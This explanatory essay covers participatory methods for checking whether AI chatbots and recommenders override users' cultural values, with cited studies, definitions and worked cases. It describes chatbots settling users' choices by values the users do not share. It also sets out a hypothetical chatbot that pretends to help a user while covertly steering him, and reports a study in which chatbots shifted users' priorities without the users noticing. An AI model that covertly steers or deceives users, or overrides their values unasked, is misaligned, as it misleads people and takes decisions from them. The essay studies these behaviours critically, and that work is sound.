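# Participatory and community feedback methods for checking whether an AI system overrides users' cultural values

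## The check in three steps: ask, compare, revise

In participatory and community feedback methods, people who use an AI system or are affected by it judge its output, so that developers can find and correct faults they would otherwise miss. One use of these methods is to check whether a system overrides its users' cultural values. A cultural value is a view about what people should do or prize, shared by most but rarely all members of a group with a common way of life. A system overrides such a value when it settles a user's question according to a conflicting value, without being asked to and without showing the alternative. The system may be a chatbot that gives advice, a recommender that ranks videos or courses, or an allocation system that distributes a scarce good such as donated food.

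*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in India about health chatbots with five civil-society organisations (CSOs), non-profit bodies that work directly with communities. The CSOs wanted replies that take account of a user's social and family setting and do not treat her problem in narrowly individualistic terms. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her family is against her taking a training course. A reply that she is free to ignore them would treat her problem in this narrow way.

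The reply may be correct about her rights. But it answers her question by putting personal independence first, and she did not say that she ranks it above the other values involved. She may have to go on living with her family, and may think that a daughter or wife should persuade them rather than defy them. The CSOs also wanted replies to begin by asking for missing details and to reassure without prescribing. Those details matter here because a family that worries about the journey home after dark calls for different advice from one that thinks women should not work.

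The check starts by asking the people concerned how they judge this particular reply, because general advice from five organisations is not enough to predict their answer. Researchers show the reply to women in a similar position, usually next to a different reply to the same question, and ask which is better.

The researchers then compare the replies the women prefer with the replies the chatbot gives. They ask the chatbot many questions of the same kind, such as questions about a marriage the parents oppose, a job in another city, or the care of an ageing father, because a single reply could be an accident rather than a habit of the system. Suppose there are 100 such questions (the numbers are invented). On 70 of them, most of the women prefer a reply that gives weight to the family's view, and the chatbot gives such a reply on 20. The gap is the difference between what people judge right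 and what the system does, here 50 questions in 100.

In the last step, developers revise the system. They can add training examples in which the chatbot asks why the family objects. They can also change the objective, meaning what the system is built to maximise or the rule it uses to rank options, or rewrite the instructions that describe how it should behave. Then they ask and compare again to see whether the gap has shrunk.

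A chatbot revised to tell women to obey their families would be no improvement, because it would override the values of every woman who has already decided to take the course. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an advocate of public involvement in AI and a partner in the Indian study, describes a harder case in *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* that shows what a better revision might look like. A woman writes in a mixture of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safe, but she does not want him in jail. The bad reply, in English, cites the domestic violence statute and directs her to a protection officer or a magistrate. One of the better replies offers a confidential helpline in her own language. Another explains that a court can order her husband not to harm her, and that this is different from sending him to jail. Both give her something she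 can do while respecting her wish to keep him out of jail. CIP made up the scenario to promote its method, so it is not evidence that the method works, but it shows that a chatbot can respect a user's values without withholding help.

### Where a system's default values come from

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, picks up its default values from several sources, some of which its developers control only loosely. A chatbot may therefore rank independence above family even if nobody at the company that built it chose that ranking.

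The earliest influence on a model's values is its training text. A model starts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, much of it in English and from the web. If most of those writers treat an adult's career as her own decision, the model becomes more likely to reply that way. CIP blames English-language training data for much of the poor performance of chatbots outside the West. It is hard to say how much of a model's values comes from this stage, and the most detailed study of how values shift in later training excludes this stage by design.

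That study concerns the next stage, fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In its simplest form, the dataset pairs requests with good responses, and the training makes the model as likely as possible to give those responses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models and tracked their stances on topics such as immigration and abortion. The choice of dataset made a large difference. One small model became much more neutral on immigration (the probability of a neutral stance rose by 0.38) after training on real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. When trained instead on machine-written instructions and answers, the same model hardly moved towards neutrality and became more supportive of immigration, by 0.15. The researchers think the neutrality probably arose because GPT-3.5 tended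 to avoid taking sides, in which case a model can pick up its stance from the model that wrote its training examples.

Developers usually follow this with human preference data. A preference dataset is a collection of prompts with responses that people have marked as preferred or not. A common method fits a score *r* to these marks, so that the probability of people preferring response *a* to response *b* is

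P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. There is one score for everybody, whatever values the raters hold. If 80% of raters prefer "you are free to ignore them" to a reply that asks about the family, the fitted difference is the logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39. The model then trains to earn a high score, less a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from its starting point. If it began with no leaning between the two replies, the best it can do under that rule is to give them in the ratio 4 to the power 1/β. At β = 0.5 that is 16 to 1, so a view that a fifth of the raters hold appears in about 6% of replies. A weaker penalty makes the ratio more lopsided still.

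This arithmetic is idealised, but experiments have given similar results. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built training sets from American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They varied one group's share of the data from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. On questions covered in training, the models' answers leaned further towards the larger group than the data did, under all five training sequences they tried. The effect was much weaker when the models reasoned before answering. A developer therefore cannot infer a model's values from the proportions in its training data.

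Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training rarely realigned the values a model had learned in fine-tuning, because the preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets tend to express the same values. If people choose between two versions of "ignore them" and one is better phrased, the model learns about phrasing rather than values.

Written rules are the remaining source. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long description of the values and conduct it wants from them. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training conversations and rank possible responses. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, of October 2026, reorganises that document around five values, including human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI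 Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from it that warns against a model privately deciding what a person really wants and so substituting its own judgement for theirs.

On paper, at least one large developer already opposes something close to overriding, but that does not settle how its chatbot will treat the woman with the training course. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, and one could cite that as easily to defend "you are free to ignore them" as to criticise it. Anthropic also warns that Claude's outputs may not always follow the constitution, so someone has to check them.

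Recommenders and allocation systems can override users' values without expressing a view, because the objective they optimise already reflects someone's values. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes how designers typically test a recommender on measures such as clicks, engagement time or purchases. The values of the platform and its design team take priority, supplemented by the team's own picture of what other people value. Suppose the woman looks for her course on a website that ranks by clicks. Residential courses in distant cities might come first because they attract attention, while the nearby evening course, which her family would accept, appears on the fourth page. Nobody has told her to ignore her family, but the ranking gives no weight to their consent. Similarly, a system that allocates donated food might minimise driving distance or favour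 the poorest districts, and choosing either rule involves a judgement about what is fair.

### Origins in design research

The idea of asking the people affected is older than machine learning. Participatory design grew out of the Scandinavian movement for workplace democracy, where from the 1970s researchers worked with trade unions to give workers a say in the technology their employers were introducing. As Ekstrand and colleagues recount, it rested on two commitments, user participation and a concern with the politics of design, above all with who has the power to decide. In value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed in the United States from the 1990s, practitioners identify the values at stake, study how the people affected understand them, and examine how technical features support or hinder them. They also consider people who don't use the system but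 are affected by it, such as the woman's family in the running example. The three-step check borrows from both traditions but is more modest than full participatory design, since people judge a system that someone else has already built. Ekstrand and colleagues consider this a limitation, because people who only evaluate others' designs have little influence over which values go into them.

### The argument for the check

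People who favour such checks rarely set out their reasoning in full. It can be reconstructed as four premises:

1. Members of a community can recognise overriding that developers miss.
2. Researchers can elicit their judgements faithfully, that is, get people to state or show how they really judge an output.
3. A gap between those judgements and the system's outputs indicates overriding.
4. Closing the gap reduces overriding at an acceptable cost.

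If all four premises hold, developers have good reason to run the check and act on what it finds. If only premises 1 to 3 hold, the check is still useful as a diagnosis, and someone choosing between chatbots could use the result even if no developer did. If premise 2 or 3 fails, the numbers have no clear meaning, and a revision based on them could move the system closer to users' values or further away.

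Each premise can fail. Users may not recognize cultural misalignment, because they normally see one reply and not the others the model could have given, and they can mistake a machine's fluent advice for expertise. CIP nevertheless asserts the first premise outright, saying that when a model is culturally misaligned, "it's the users who recognize it first." People who work closely with a community may not be able to stand in for its users either. The CSO representatives told Hamna and colleagues that their observations came from their own experience and could not replace input from actual users.

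Asking can go wrong even when the woman knows what she thinks. She may give the answer she expects the interviewer to like, or the one that is safe to give with her mother-in-law in the next room. If both replies on the screen are poor, her choice between them reveals little about the reply she wanted.

A gap can have causes unrelated to values. The women may reject the chatbot's reply because it is too long or because it is in English. The check can also miss a real override. If most of the women asked like being told "you are free to ignore them", that question shows no gap, even though the reply still overrides the values of a woman who puts her family first.

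As for the last premise, a developer could close the gap by making the chatbot defer to families in general. The score would improve, but women who used the chatbot because nobody at home took their side would lose their one source of supportive advice. Revision also costs money and takes the time of the people consulted, and training that changes how a model talks about families may also change behaviour that nobody thought to test.

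## When a system overrides a cultural value and when it only disagrees

The argument for the check needs a meaning of "overriding" precise enough that two researchers who read the same reply would usually agree on whether it happened. An output overrides a user's cultural value when four conditions hold together:

1. The user holds a value, common in her group, that bears on the choice in question.
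2. The output settles the choice by a value that conflicts with hers.
3. She did not ask for that, and the output shows her no alternative.
4. The conflict is not about a fact.

If a woman believes that a daughter should get her parents' agreement before leaving for a training course, and a chatbot tells her only that she is free to ignore them, all four conditions hold. The same reply to a neighbour who doesn't share that belief does not override her values, even if most women in the town think she is wrong. A group's views are sometimes poor evidence of what one of its members thinks.

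The definition does not depend on what the developers intended or what information the system had, because a message seldom shows which of the two women sent it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70 of every 100 women who send the question want their family's consent first and 30 do not. The reply "You are free to ignore them" then overrides the values of 70 women, and "do as your family wishes" overrides those of 30. A reply that asks what she wants, or sets out both courses fairly, overrides no one's values. But the reply has to offer a real alternative, which a closing line saying that every family is different does not do.

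The condition about facts requires distinguishing what people believe is true from what they think ought to be true. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) had to make this distinction in *PLURAL* when they turned an international values survey into training examples for language models. They sorted 59 groups of survey questions into views about how people should behave (children should be obedient), perceptions of the world (an election was rigged) and foundational convictions (God exists). Two of the researchers sorted the groups independently and agreed on about 80% of them. The distinction is therefore usable, but careful people will classify a fair number of questions differently.

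Whether a system overrides a value is a separate question from whether the override is justified. A father in a community that approves of early marriage might ask a chatbot how to arrange a marriage for his 14-year-old daughter. If the chatbot gives him only reasons against it and the number of a child-protection line, it overrides his value, and the law and the girl's rights justify the override. If "overriding" meant "wrongly overriding", researchers would have to decide whether each override was wrong before they could count it. Developers could also exclude an override from the count by saying they had a good reason for it.

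### Failures that resemble overriding

Several other faults can annoy the same users and lower the same scores. The table shows how each might look in a chatbot that advises the woman about her course.

| Failure | Example | Why it need not be overriding |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error about a culture | The chatbot gets the date of a festival wrong when it plans her journey | The conflict is about a fact |
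| Stereotyped depiction | It describes Indian families as strict and old-fashioned | A description settles no choice |
| Poor language | Its Hindi is stilted | The fault lies in the wording |
| Open disagreement | It recommends going, and adds that many women would persuade their family first | She can see the alternative |
| Refusal | It declines to discuss family disputes | The choice stays open |
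| Homogenisation | Over the years, letters that users write with its help come to sound alike | No single output settles anything |

These failures need different remedies, and tests for one can miss another. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) criticises evaluations that treat culture as trivia. A model may answer questions about regional dishes and festivals correctly and still tell the woman to put her career first.

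Some cases are hard to classify. If a chatbot assumes that an Indian woman must want her family's permission, it stereotypes her, and if she has already made up her mind, it also overrides her value. If the chatbot is her only private source of advice, its refusal can settle the choice in practice, because her family's "no" then stands. Korean honorifics reflect social rank, and Oh and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers a user with a chummy "Good question!", which is grammatical but awkward. An older user might well feel that the phrase slights her respect for age, but it counts as a fault of language because she was not making a choice.

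### Four hard cases

In the Indian health study by Hamna and colleagues, one of the people who wrote queries asked in Kannada whether eating papaya leaves helps against dengue, a fever spread by mosquitoes. This is a question of fact, so a reply that follows the medical evidence does not override a cultural value, whichever way the evidence points and however many neighbours believe otherwise. The people who rated the chatbots' replies in that study also found accuracy hard to judge, which is another reason to keep questions of fact out of a check that relies on community judgement.

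Suppose the patient's mother prepares the leaves, and the chatbot also tells him to stop listening to his family about medicine. This is a problem because the chatbot has decided a question of trust and respect that he never raised. A rater who dislikes this reply may be objecting to the medical advice or to the remark about the family, and a single score won't show which.

The other question, about a Hindu festival, is "I have low BP. Can I fast for Shivratri?" How dangerous a day without food is for someone with low blood pressure is a medical question, but whether the fast is worth the danger depends on the user's values. The reply "No, your health comes first" treats both as medical questions, and overrides the values of a user who would accept some risk to keep the fast. A reply could instead state the risk, describe the warning signs that should make her stop, and ask whether a lighter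 fast would satisfy her.

The word "can" makes this case difficult because she may be asking for permission, as she would ask a doctor. If so, she has asked for a verdict, but not for one that gives the fast no weight. Even if the danger were grave, a flat "no" would still be an override, though it would be easy to justify.

The remaining cases come from *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenAI researchers published contested prompts with criteria for a good answer. Members of the public wrote and rated the criteria. In one prompt, a user asks about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man married to several wives) in rural Senegal. By some criteria, a good answer has a neutral tone and no moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. Other criteria include covering the drawbacks for women or the Islamic context.

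The prompt does not reveal the user's values or any choice he is making. He could be a student writing an essay. A reply that opens by condemning polygyny therefore does not override his values, even if it irritates him. If a Senegalese woman asked whether to become a man's second wife, the same condemnation could settle her decision by a value she does not share. The definition fits the first case poorly because deciding what to mention is already a value judgement. A list of advantages steers the reader whether or not it includes the effects on wives, but neither version counts as overriding while nobody has a decision to make.

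In the last case, a manager writes that women are too emotional for leadership and asks how he can avoid hiring them without getting sued. His statement about women's temperament is a claim of fact, so correcting it doesn't override a value. His willingness to reject candidates for their sex is a value, but it is a cultural value only if the people around him share it. The public criteria are in tension here, since one requires a clear moral objection and another requires a tone that neither scolds nor applauds. A chatbot that explains the law and says it will not help him is openly disagreeing and refusing. It would override his value if it pretended to help while giving him advice that led him to hire fairly. The justification would be the women who apply, who have no part in the conversation. In a simple count, this override would count the same as the one done to the woman with the training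 course, so a count is a poor measure of how serious the overrides are.

### What AI suggestions do to writing and priorities

Overriding would matter less if users ignored outputs that clashed with their values. The closest cross-cultural experiment on whether they do concerns writing rather than advice. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They randomly assigned each person to write with or without AI. Everyone wrote short English texts about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity and a favourite festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Whenever the 36 Indians and 29 Americans with AI paused, they saw a suggestion of up to ten words from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which they could accept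 by pressing a key. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

The researchers measured how similar two texts were by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its content and computing the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A higher cosine means more similar texts. Average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Dividing this increase by the typical spread of the scores gives an effect size of 0.44, conventionally considered small to medium. The researchers then compared each nationality's AI-assisted texts with the other's unaided texts. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing by 0.22 on the same standardised scale, and American writing towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12.

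The significance test for the main result overstates its certainty because it treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them. The Indians also took more of their text from the model (53%, against 42% for the Americans), which may explain part of the difference in direction. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) raises the worry that similarity scores like these respond to length first, but that probably matters little here, since all four groups wrote texts of similar length.

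The most striking result came from the emails, where a program trained to tell Indian from American authors was right 82.9% of the time on those written without AI and 60% on those written with it. Always guessing "Indian" would have scored about 55% on the AI-assisted emails. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that AI changes how people write at a deeper level than their choice of topic. Stock phrases may explain some of the drop in accuracy. The most common suggestions for the email included "finds you well", and people who accept the same pleasantries will sound alike even if they think differently about bosses.

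The experiment found homogenisation, mainly of style, but it is weak evidence of overriding. Participants accepted only 12.3% of the suggestions they saw, and a favourite food is mostly a matter of taste. The essays on Diwali are stronger evidence. One unaided writer described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family, while an assisted one wrote about lights, sweets and new clothes. But there is little sign that the suggestions changed people's choice of subject. Among Indians, 13 of 24 unaided writers picked an Indian public figure, compared with 16 of 36 with suggestions, and the researchers warn that the sample is too small for strong conclusions.

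*PLURAL*, by Agarwal and colleagues, cites a 2026 paper that deals more directly with values. In it, Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha examine how language models homogenise the values expressed in arguments about contested topics. Vashistha co-wrote all three papers, so a replication by another group would help.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured users' priorities directly, although only among Americans. They asked 200 adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. In one, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed to help them reason but never to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Everyone then filled in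 a questionnaire about their own values.

Participants who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (standardised effects of 0.37 to 0.51). The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI. Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict who had shifted, which gives some support to the concern that users don't notice such influence. No one in the study talked to a person instead, so it is unclear whether that would have had the same effect.

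None of these conversations involved overriding, because the chatbots left the decision to the participants. But their priorities shifted on the same issue as in the woman's case, how to weigh personal plans against family ties. A check that looks only for replies that make the decision would miss this shift.

### Whether deference entrenches injustice

Ethical relativists hold that right and wrong depend on a culture's standards. Someone can favour community checks without being a relativist, but a developer who treats a community's answers as the standard may end up behaving like one. If most people in a district think women should not work outside the home, a chatbot adjusted to their answers will repeat that view to the woman who asks about her course, and may add to the pressure on her.

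In *PLURAL*, Agarwal and colleagues chose not to filter the values in their survey, so if a respondent thought men have more right to jobs than women, their method generates training examples arguing for that view. Models trained on data from five countries moved closer to those countries' profiles on most cultural dimensions but hardly changed on gender equality. The researchers suspect that existing safety training limited the change. They leave open whether a closer match would have represented those countries faithfully or reproduced harmful bias.

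One reply is that a community's preferences can guide a chatbot's advice only within human rights limits, such as those of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. A relativist can object that the Declaration is also the product of particular traditions. The more practical difficulty is that human rights don't determine most advice. The woman has a right not to be locked in the house, but that doesn't settle whether she should defy her parents or spend another month persuading them.

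Models also don't apply such limits consistently. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, translated them from English into seven other languages, and put them to eleven models. They scored the answers from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). Most models endorsed restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 was the most extreme case, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The models also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil rights, and instructing them to champion government authority or individual rights shifted their answers considerably.

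The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, the prompts were machine-translated, and the restrictions on rights always came from a government, never from a family or village. So it is a guess that a woman writing in Hindi would get a weaker defence of her freedom against her relatives. Still, a developer who plans to use rights as a limit should test that limit in every language the system serves.

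The other reply starts from disagreement within the community. Oh and colleagues point out that a model that discusses gun control in terms of individual liberty takes a recognisably American position, yet many Americans put public safety first. They argue that no single view can stand for a culture, and that paying attention to culture does not mean accepting all its norms uncritically. The definition of overriding fits this reply because it refers to the value the user herself holds, whether or not most of her community shares it.

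This protects dissenters who use the system, but not people whom a user wants to control. If the father asks how to keep his daughter from the course, respect for his values favours helping him, and the argument against helping has to rest on her rights. Appealing to dissent also helps little where nobody dissents aloud. A woman who has heard since childhood that courses are for her brothers may sincerely say that her family is right, and a reply that agrees with her would not override her values. The chatbot could still mention that other women in her position have taken courses, and how they managed it, without overriding her values, since the choice would remain hers.

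## Who can judge for a community, and what say they get

According to premise 1, members of a community can recognise when an AI system overrides their cultural values in ways that developers miss. How plausible this is depends on the role in which a person judges.

The woman with the training course knows better than anyone whether "you are free to ignore them" conflicts with something she values. Overriding is defined in terms of her own values, so her judgment of her own case is close to final, but a researcher can learn nothing about her neighbour from it.

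She can also judge as an expert in her own experience. She knows how families in her town react to open defiance, which a developer abroad may not. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) recruited blind and partially sighted people in Britain, and residents of two Indian states, for workshops on how AI draws culturally important objects. They treated participants as "individual experts in their experience" and not as representatives of everyone like them. One of the objects was a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille. When the researchers asked GPT-4o what a good picture of one should show, its list included a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person.

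Participants can also act as representatives, whose judgement counts for other people too. This can be justified if researchers drew them at random from a known population, in large enough numbers to support an estimate, or if the people they represent chose them and can dismiss them. Most people who take part in community checks meet neither condition.

Researchers make a mistake when they collect answers from people in one role and report them as if they came from people in another. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 benchmarks (standard tests) of how language models handle culture. It found that many designers let a few annotators, the people who label the examples, stand for the norms of a whole group, and its table marks this fault in 16 cases. If three Indian women call a chatbot's reply disrespectful, researchers would need far more evidence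 before they could say that Indian culture condemns it.

### Whether residents notice what outsiders miss

Hamna and colleagues support their use of local judges by citing *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024), which collected over 65,000 annotations of images from 15 to 25 people in each of Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. In one task, one annotator from each region looked at a single picture of a bag, car, cooking pot, dog, plate of food or storefront, and said which regions had objects and backgrounds like those in the picture. Some pictures were photographs taken in the three regions, and others came from two image generators given prompts such as "car in Africa".

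Residents recognised photographs of their own region more often than outsiders did. Residents accepted plain scenes, such as a bag with no regional pattern, that outsiders did not associate with the place. Results for generated images were mixed, but outsiders often accepted stereotypes that residents rejected, such as simple cooking pots for Southeast Asia, meat and potatoes for Europe, and rural scenes with rudimentary buildings for Africa. In a survey afterwards, one annotator in Southeast Asia described looking for "classy or elegant" places when judging whether a scene was European.

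This supports premise 1, but less firmly than the one-sentence summary by Hamna and colleagues suggests. The finding about stereotypes rests mainly on examples and survey answers. A "resident" of Africa may have been judging a photograph from a country thousands of kilometres away, and some annotators looked things up on Google. Residents also disagreed about whether some photographs from their own region showed a cooking pot. It is also easier to notice that a picture looks wrong than that a reply places independence above family. The experiment makes it plausible that some residents will spot faults that outsiders miss, if someone shows them the output and asks.

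Hall, Bell and colleagues recommend asking both insiders and outsiders, since the contrast between them can reveal stereotypes. A developer could do the same with advice by showing each pair of replies to women in the town and to its own staff. This would show the developer which replies only the women object to, which it would otherwise have missed, and which ones only the staff object to, which it might have tried to correct even though no user minded them.

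### Why a country is a poor stand-in for a culture

AlKhamissi and colleagues found that benchmark designers often use the country as their unit of culture. SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE treats Arabic as representing a single Middle Eastern culture. The paper's table marks six benchmarks as having this fault. That may be too few, since NormAd, which tests etiquette in 75 countries, isn't marked. The researchers picked the benchmarks by hand and don't claim that the selection represents the field.

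Relying on a national average can lead a developer to override a group's values. Suppose a country has two groups of equal size. In the first, 90% of women want their family's consent before they leave for a course, and in the second, 30% do. A national survey finds 60%, so the developer makes the chatbot advise everyone to get their family's consent first. That advice overrides the values of 70% of women in the second group, though the developer can cite a national majority in favour of it.

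Borders also separate people who share a way of life and group together people who don't. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from building World Wide Dishes, a collection of dishes and food customs contributed by volunteers. An older dataset lists a single dish, "pottage", for eight African countries that each have their own version. The Semliki River, on the border between Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, has changed course several times in recent decades, so some groups have changed nationality without moving.

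Their own collection had similar problems. Nigeria had the most dishes, 103, but one organiser noticed that the Hausa, one of the country's three largest ethnic groups, were under-represented. All 33 dishes listed for the Philippines came from one person.

It helps to consult groups smaller than a nation. Johnson and colleagues ran separate workshops for Kerala and Tamil Nadu because people in one state may not know the other's traditional objects, such as Kerala's racing snake boats. But a state, like a nation, contains many religions, classes and generations. AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the nation as one layer among several, partly because regulation is often national. If a woman asks a chatbot what a court can do about her violent husband, the right answer depends on which country's law applies, whatever her culture.

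### Where researchers find their judges

Each common way of recruiting judges reaches some people and leaves out others.

| Method | Whom it reaches | Whom it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| National sample | A cross-section by age, sex, income and region | Small groups, which supply too few people to analyse |
| Online panel | People in many countries, quickly | People without a device, an account or the panel's language |
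| Paid data workers | Speakers of a chosen language, for repeated tasks | People who can't or don't do such work |
| CSOs | Poor, rural or stigmatised groups, through staff who know them | People who have no contact with the organisation |
| Workshops through personal networks | People who trust the researchers enough to talk at length | Anyone outside those networks |

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which a national sample of about 1,000 American adults voted on principles for a chatbot. If half of a random sample that size dislikes a reply, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. But a community that makes up 2% of the population supplies only about 20 of those people. If half of them dislike the reply, the margin is about 22 points, so the true share could be anywhere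 from 28% to 72%. Researchers can recruit extra people from small communities, but they have to know in advance which communities matter.

Online panels cover more countries. PRISM, a preference dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, contains ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and answered a survey about themselves. The researchers recruited them through Prolific and included samples matched to the British and American censuses. AlKhamissi and colleagues credit PRISM with progress against the English-speaking bias of earlier datasets, but the conversations were in English, so a woman who speaks only Kannada could not have taken part. PRISM averaged 20 people per country, and fewer outside Britain and the United States, which had large samples.

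Later datasets differ in language and in what participants contribute. In the Indian health study, speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam wrote the questions and judged the answers. In CoVal, the OpenAI dataset described earlier, members of the public wrote the criteria for a good answer.

The Indian study gained this depth by drawing on a small, narrow group of people. Hamna and colleagues relied on 15 data workers recruited through Karya, an organisation that offers paid digital work to people with few opportunities. The workers were aged 19 to 36, 11 were women, and 14 had been to university. All of them regularly used chatbots. They could judge the language well and say how a reply would strike them, but they would have had to guess how it would strike a 60-year-old woman who left school at 12 and borrows her son's phone.

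The researchers also consulted CSOs because many of them work directly with low-income and rural people. CSOs seldom have the staff to rate hundreds of replies, so the researchers asked them which topics and qualities mattered and left the rating to the data workers. A CSO probably hears more from people who come to it with a problem than from those who manage without it.

Workshops are better for finding out why people object than for counting how many do. Johnson and colleagues recruited 27 people through their own networks and spoke with them in hour-long online sessions, all in English.

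Combining methods may not fill the gaps, because different methods can miss the same people. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) observe in *Power to the People?* that invitations to participate typically fail to reach the very worst-off: people with low literacy, no spare time or no place in the right networks. A woman whose family controls her phone and movements fits that description, and a chatbot's advice about her family could matter a great deal to her.

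### From being consulted to owning the data

Suitable judges can be given different amounts of say. A developer or researcher may only consult them, or may let them help design the test. The judges may also have a veto, or own the data or the system itself.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their workshops are an example of consultation. Participants explained what makes a picture of a guide cane acceptable, but the researchers decided how to use the answers. They left out points on which participants disagreed, such as whether a cane may have red reflective tape, and concede that this risks reproducing the dominant view. Ordinary preference training gives people no more say. Suresh and colleagues point out that raters usually just rank pairs of outputs according to goals the developer has set.

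World Wide Dishes let participants help design the data collection. In focus groups beforehand, community members proposed details that the organisers would not have thought to record, such as the utensils people use or the time of day they eat a dish. Researchers use the collection to test AI systems and can only test for what it records. Similarly, women who helped design a test of family advice might insist that it cover situations where a mother-in-law can read the chat over the user's shoulder.

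*Beyond Bias*, a collaboration between the company Gooey.AI and Goethe-Institut India, extends co-design from tests to the AI system itself. It combines joint dataset creation, models fine-tuned by artists, and governance rules that participants help write. The project has also faced tensions over authorship and ownership.

The nearest case to a community veto is Masakhane, a network of over 400 people from more than 20 countries who organised themselves to improve machine translation for African languages. Birhane and colleagues report that participants vote on meeting agendas and can veto or object to proposals in forums, but don't mention anyone using the veto. They also warn that companies can take the resulting data and tools for their own products, which a veto inside the network could not prevent.

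A community's refusal has more force when the community owns the data. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build speech recognition and spell-checkers. They held the recordings, so their refusal to share the data with companies was effective, and they drew up protocols for controlling it. Birhane and colleagues report that the community insists that Māori people build any technology that uses the recordings and benefit directly from it. Similarly, a women's group that owned the record of its members' judgements could license it to a developer on condition that the developer publish the gap, although the developer would still control the chatbot.

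In *6-Pack of Care*, Tang and Green propose that communities also own the system. They want many small AI systems that a school, union or neighbourhood could inspect, correct and switch off. They concede that keeping a system local doesn't prove the community controls it.

The law could also strengthen people's say without making them owners. CivicDataLab's *ParakhAI* is a proposed Indian framework for auditing high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who receives a public benefit. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology selected the organisation to help create it. The framework would include public consultation in a repeating cycle with development, deployment and assessment, and it distinguishes participation required by regulation from voluntary participation. CivicDataLab reports no completed audits. Its outline also leaves open what a developer must do when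 people object, so participants might only be consulted.

### The case against participation without power

Some critics think that consultation alone can do harm. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", and Birhane and colleagues share the concern. Their argument can be set out in four premises:

- Developers decide what happens to the judgements they collect.
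- Giving those judgements is work, and it is valuable to the developer.
- People who can't change or stop the system receive little of that value.
- A developer that has consulted people can present its system as having their approval, whether or not anything changed.

The conclusion is that participation without power takes people's labour and uses it to legitimise the system.

Developers control the outcome in most of the cases above. Suresh and colleagues note that even when members of the public vote on rules for a model, their votes are not guaranteed to have an effect, and voters cannot see what effect they had, because that depends on the complicated training that follows.

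Judging is clearly work. Sloane and colleagues also count posting photographs online and solving picture puzzles to log in to websites as work, since both can produce training data. They ask developers to obtain consent, offer an alternative and pay those who choose to take part. A developer that did all this would partly answer the charge of extraction.

It is harder to show that participants receive little in return. Birhane and colleagues describe the commercial capture of Masakhane's work as a danger but don't report that it has happened, and neither paper measures who gained from a project. A woman who takes part gains something if the chatbot stops overriding her values, even if the company gains more. Otherwise she gets only any fee she was paid.

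The claim about legitimacy relies on history and examples from other fields. Birhane and colleagues recount that in the 1920s, British colonial administrators ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs and used this appearance of participation to claim legitimacy. Sloane and colleagues point to cities that require workshops with residents before approving building projects, though the experts may ignore what residents say. These precedents make the worry reasonable, but neither paper offers evidence that consultation has led people to accept an AI system they would otherwise have rejected.

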